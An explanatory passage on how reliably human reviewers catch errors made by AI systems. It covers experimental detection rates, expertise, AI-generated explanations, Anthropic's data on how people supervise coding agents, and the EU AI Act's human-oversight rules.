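Reviewers also reject right answers. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who checked AI answers against a full article accepted about 26% of the wrong answers and rejected about 9% of the right ones. At those rates, someone reviewing 1,000 answers with 50 errors would catch 37 of the errors and reject about 86 right answers. Rejecting a right answer does little harm if it then goes to someone who can determine whether it is correct. But if the reviewer replaces it with her own guess, the final result could be worse than the model's unreviewed output.

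Another reply is that experts would do better than the mostly non-expert participants in Zhou and colleagues' study. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 sessions with the programming agent Claude Code, provides some support for this. Sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success (the user's goal achieved, with firm evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time, and experts 15%. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work and its estimated value.

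However, Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct it. Catching errors therefore counted toward a user's expertise rating, so part of the result follows from how expertise was measured. The analysis also measures how well people direct an agent, but not what share of the agent's errors they catch.

Expertise is also narrow. In Anthropic's scheme, a senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner. People often turn to AI for help with things they don't know well, so the user may not be an expert in the subject of the answer. Experts miss errors too, like the physicians who overlooked most planted omissions and the consultants who recommended the wrong brand.

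An organisation can design its review to catch more errors, for example by adding a second reviewer. If each reviewer catches 60% of errors, their misses are independent, and either can block an answer, then together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). But if both find the same errors hard to see, the figure stays close to 60%. The rule for combining verdicts also matters, since majority voting worsened results for the rare cancerous cells in Epping and colleagues' data. An organisation therefore has to measure how much its design helps, and the experiments on displays, prompts and explanations give little reason to assume a large improvement.

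### Unexamined errors and examined errors

An error can get past a reviewer because she never examined the answer, or because she examined it and saw nothing wrong. If e is the share of answers she examines and d is the chance that examining a wrong answer reveals the error, then

share of errors that get through = 1 − e × d.

This assumes that she chooses answers within a group without any hint of which are wrong. Here is an example with invented numbers:

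| | Answers that look easy | Answers that look hard |
|---|---|---|
| Share examined | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that examining finds an error | 90% | 20% |
| Errors that get through | 91% | 82% |
| Errors that get through if she examines everything | 10% | 80% |
| Errors that get through if an expert examines the same share (finding 95% and 80%) | 90.5% | 28% |

Checking every answer would stop nearly all the errors in the easy group but achieve almost nothing in the hard group. An expert who checked no more answers than before would help the hard group a lot and the easy group very little. A manager who only counted missed errors would overlook this difference, because most errors get through in both groups.

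Records of what reviewers do can show whether they missed an error because they didn't check or because they questioned the model and let its reply reassure them. Liu and colleagues found signs of both among people who accepted many of their planted errors. Some of these people did not read the task properly and pasted in whole sections with little editing. A reminder to check might help with that, but it would do little for those who had already questioned the model and been reassured. People who relied less on the model read the task carefully at the start, verified the model's reply and then worked more independently.

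Reviewers can examine an answer and still miss errors, even when the task is easy. Writing down a patient's allergy is easy, but if an AI leaves it out of a medical note, a colleague who reads the note without knowing what the patient said will miss the omission. Spending more time on the note won't help her, because she needs a recording of the consultation to catch the error.

When nobody available can judge the answers, there is no point in reviewing them one by one. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. If all of an AI's errors are random, the most accurate policy is to always follow whichever is right more often, the AI or the person. The physics teacher can't judge the muon answer, but she can decide whether to use a model for relativity at all. She might base that decision on how it has done on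 relativity questions with answers in a textbook.

### Can AI help people judge work that they can't judge alone?

An AI system might instead help the reviewer by explaining or criticising an answer, but this works only if she can check the explanation or criticism. If a second model's criticism is that the muon answer uses the wrong lifetime for the particle, the teacher can look the lifetime up, but if the criticism is that the answer confuses two frames of reference, she is no better placed to judge that than she was to judge the answer.

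Recent experiments are not very encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people use advice that an AI bases on more than one kind of data. Explanations increased appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain must therefore have come from cases where the advice was right. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. A firm that looked only at the overall figure could think its safeguard had improved even though its staff still accepted about three in five wrong recommendations.

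Help can also improve one of Schemmer and colleagues' rates while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to accept right advice after a mistake than explanations that only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep a right answer when given wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible effects ranging from about 1% or less to 25% or more. Explanations with examples might suit someone who uses an AI because it is usually more accurate than they are, but be a poor choice for someone whose job is to catch its mistakes.

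Showing people the evidence may work better than giving them an AI's explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more often in their decisions also reported relying more on the AI, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and the one for explanations is weak. The evidence may have made people more cautious, or cautious people may have looked for it. The pattern fits a result from Irons and colleagues, whose participants caught more errors with the source than with an AI's explanation.

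None of these experiments settles whether AI help extends what people can judge. To show that it does, researchers would have to find answers that reviewers get wrong or can't assess alone, give some reviewers help, and count how many more errors those reviewers reject. The help would also have to come from a system instructed to look for faults, unlike the one Irons and colleagues used. Rejecting a wrong answer without knowing the right one would count as a success, since a safeguard needs only to stop the error and pass the question on.

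### Does supervision fall as agents take on harder tasks?

An AI agent may take dozens of actions in a row, so a person supervising it has to decide when to check its work and how carefully. Anthropic has published two sets of figures on this that seem at first to conflict.

The first set covers the programming interface that other companies use to build Claude into their products. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The share of actions with no human involvement was about two and a half times as high on the complex tasks. The second set comes from Claude Code, where people interrupted the agent more often as tasks became more complex.

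The two sets measure different things. The first counts the share of single actions with a person involved, and Anthropic couldn't link those actions into whole jobs. Suppose a simple job takes two actions and a person approves both, while a complex one takes 200 and she approves 130. The share she approves falls from 100% to 65%, even though she makes 65 times as many approvals. The figures therefore show that people oversee a smaller share of an agent's actions on complex tasks, but not whether they put less effort into supervising the whole job.

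Anthropic's figures on human involvement show little about how good the supervision is. Claude classified both task complexity and human involvement, and it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. People may also approve an action without reading it, or interrupt for reasons other than an error. In Claude Code, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

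Supervision also changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they have stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is a sensible use of limited attention if they notice the trouble. But Anthropic has an interest in showing that customers can safely give its product more freedom, and it acknowledges other explanations, such as that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks and that the default settings push new users towards approving every step. Software is also easier to test than most work, so the same habits could be riskier in law or medicine.

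On the programming interface, the simplest tasks had the most human involvement, so these patterns don't fit the worry that people neglect easy tasks. But approving a one-line edit takes a moment, whereas approving every step of writing a compiler could take days. The figures may reflect how long checking takes more than where people think the errors are.

An agent can also ask for supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This could direct people's attention to the steps that need it, but an agent has no reason to ask when it is confident in a wrong answer, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

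### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, education and border control. The European Commission has estimated that these make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market, so the rule doesn't cover most everyday use of chatbots.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, available on the European Commission's website, requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical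 features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for hiring and education, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For systems built into products already subject to EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

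Article 14 mentions detecting anomalies, but it sets no detection rate and doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. It requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness might lead an overseer to examine an answer she would otherwise have accepted without checking, but it can't help her see an error that she lacks the knowledge to recognize or that isn't visible in the output.

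Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires only providers to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the organisations that use the system, where workload, motivation and management also contribute to it. These organisations must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, but a provider cannot control how many cases an hour an employer gives them. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator would have to know the right decision, and in many cases nobody knows it. They suggest that the technical standards being written to accompany the Act should refer to current research on the bias.

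Organisations could partly overcome this difficulty by planting known errors and counting how many their overseers catch. If overseers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 71% and 87%. The test would not measure how well overseers catch kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant. It could also overstate how many errors overseers usually catch, because planting errors makes them more common and so probably less likely to be missed.
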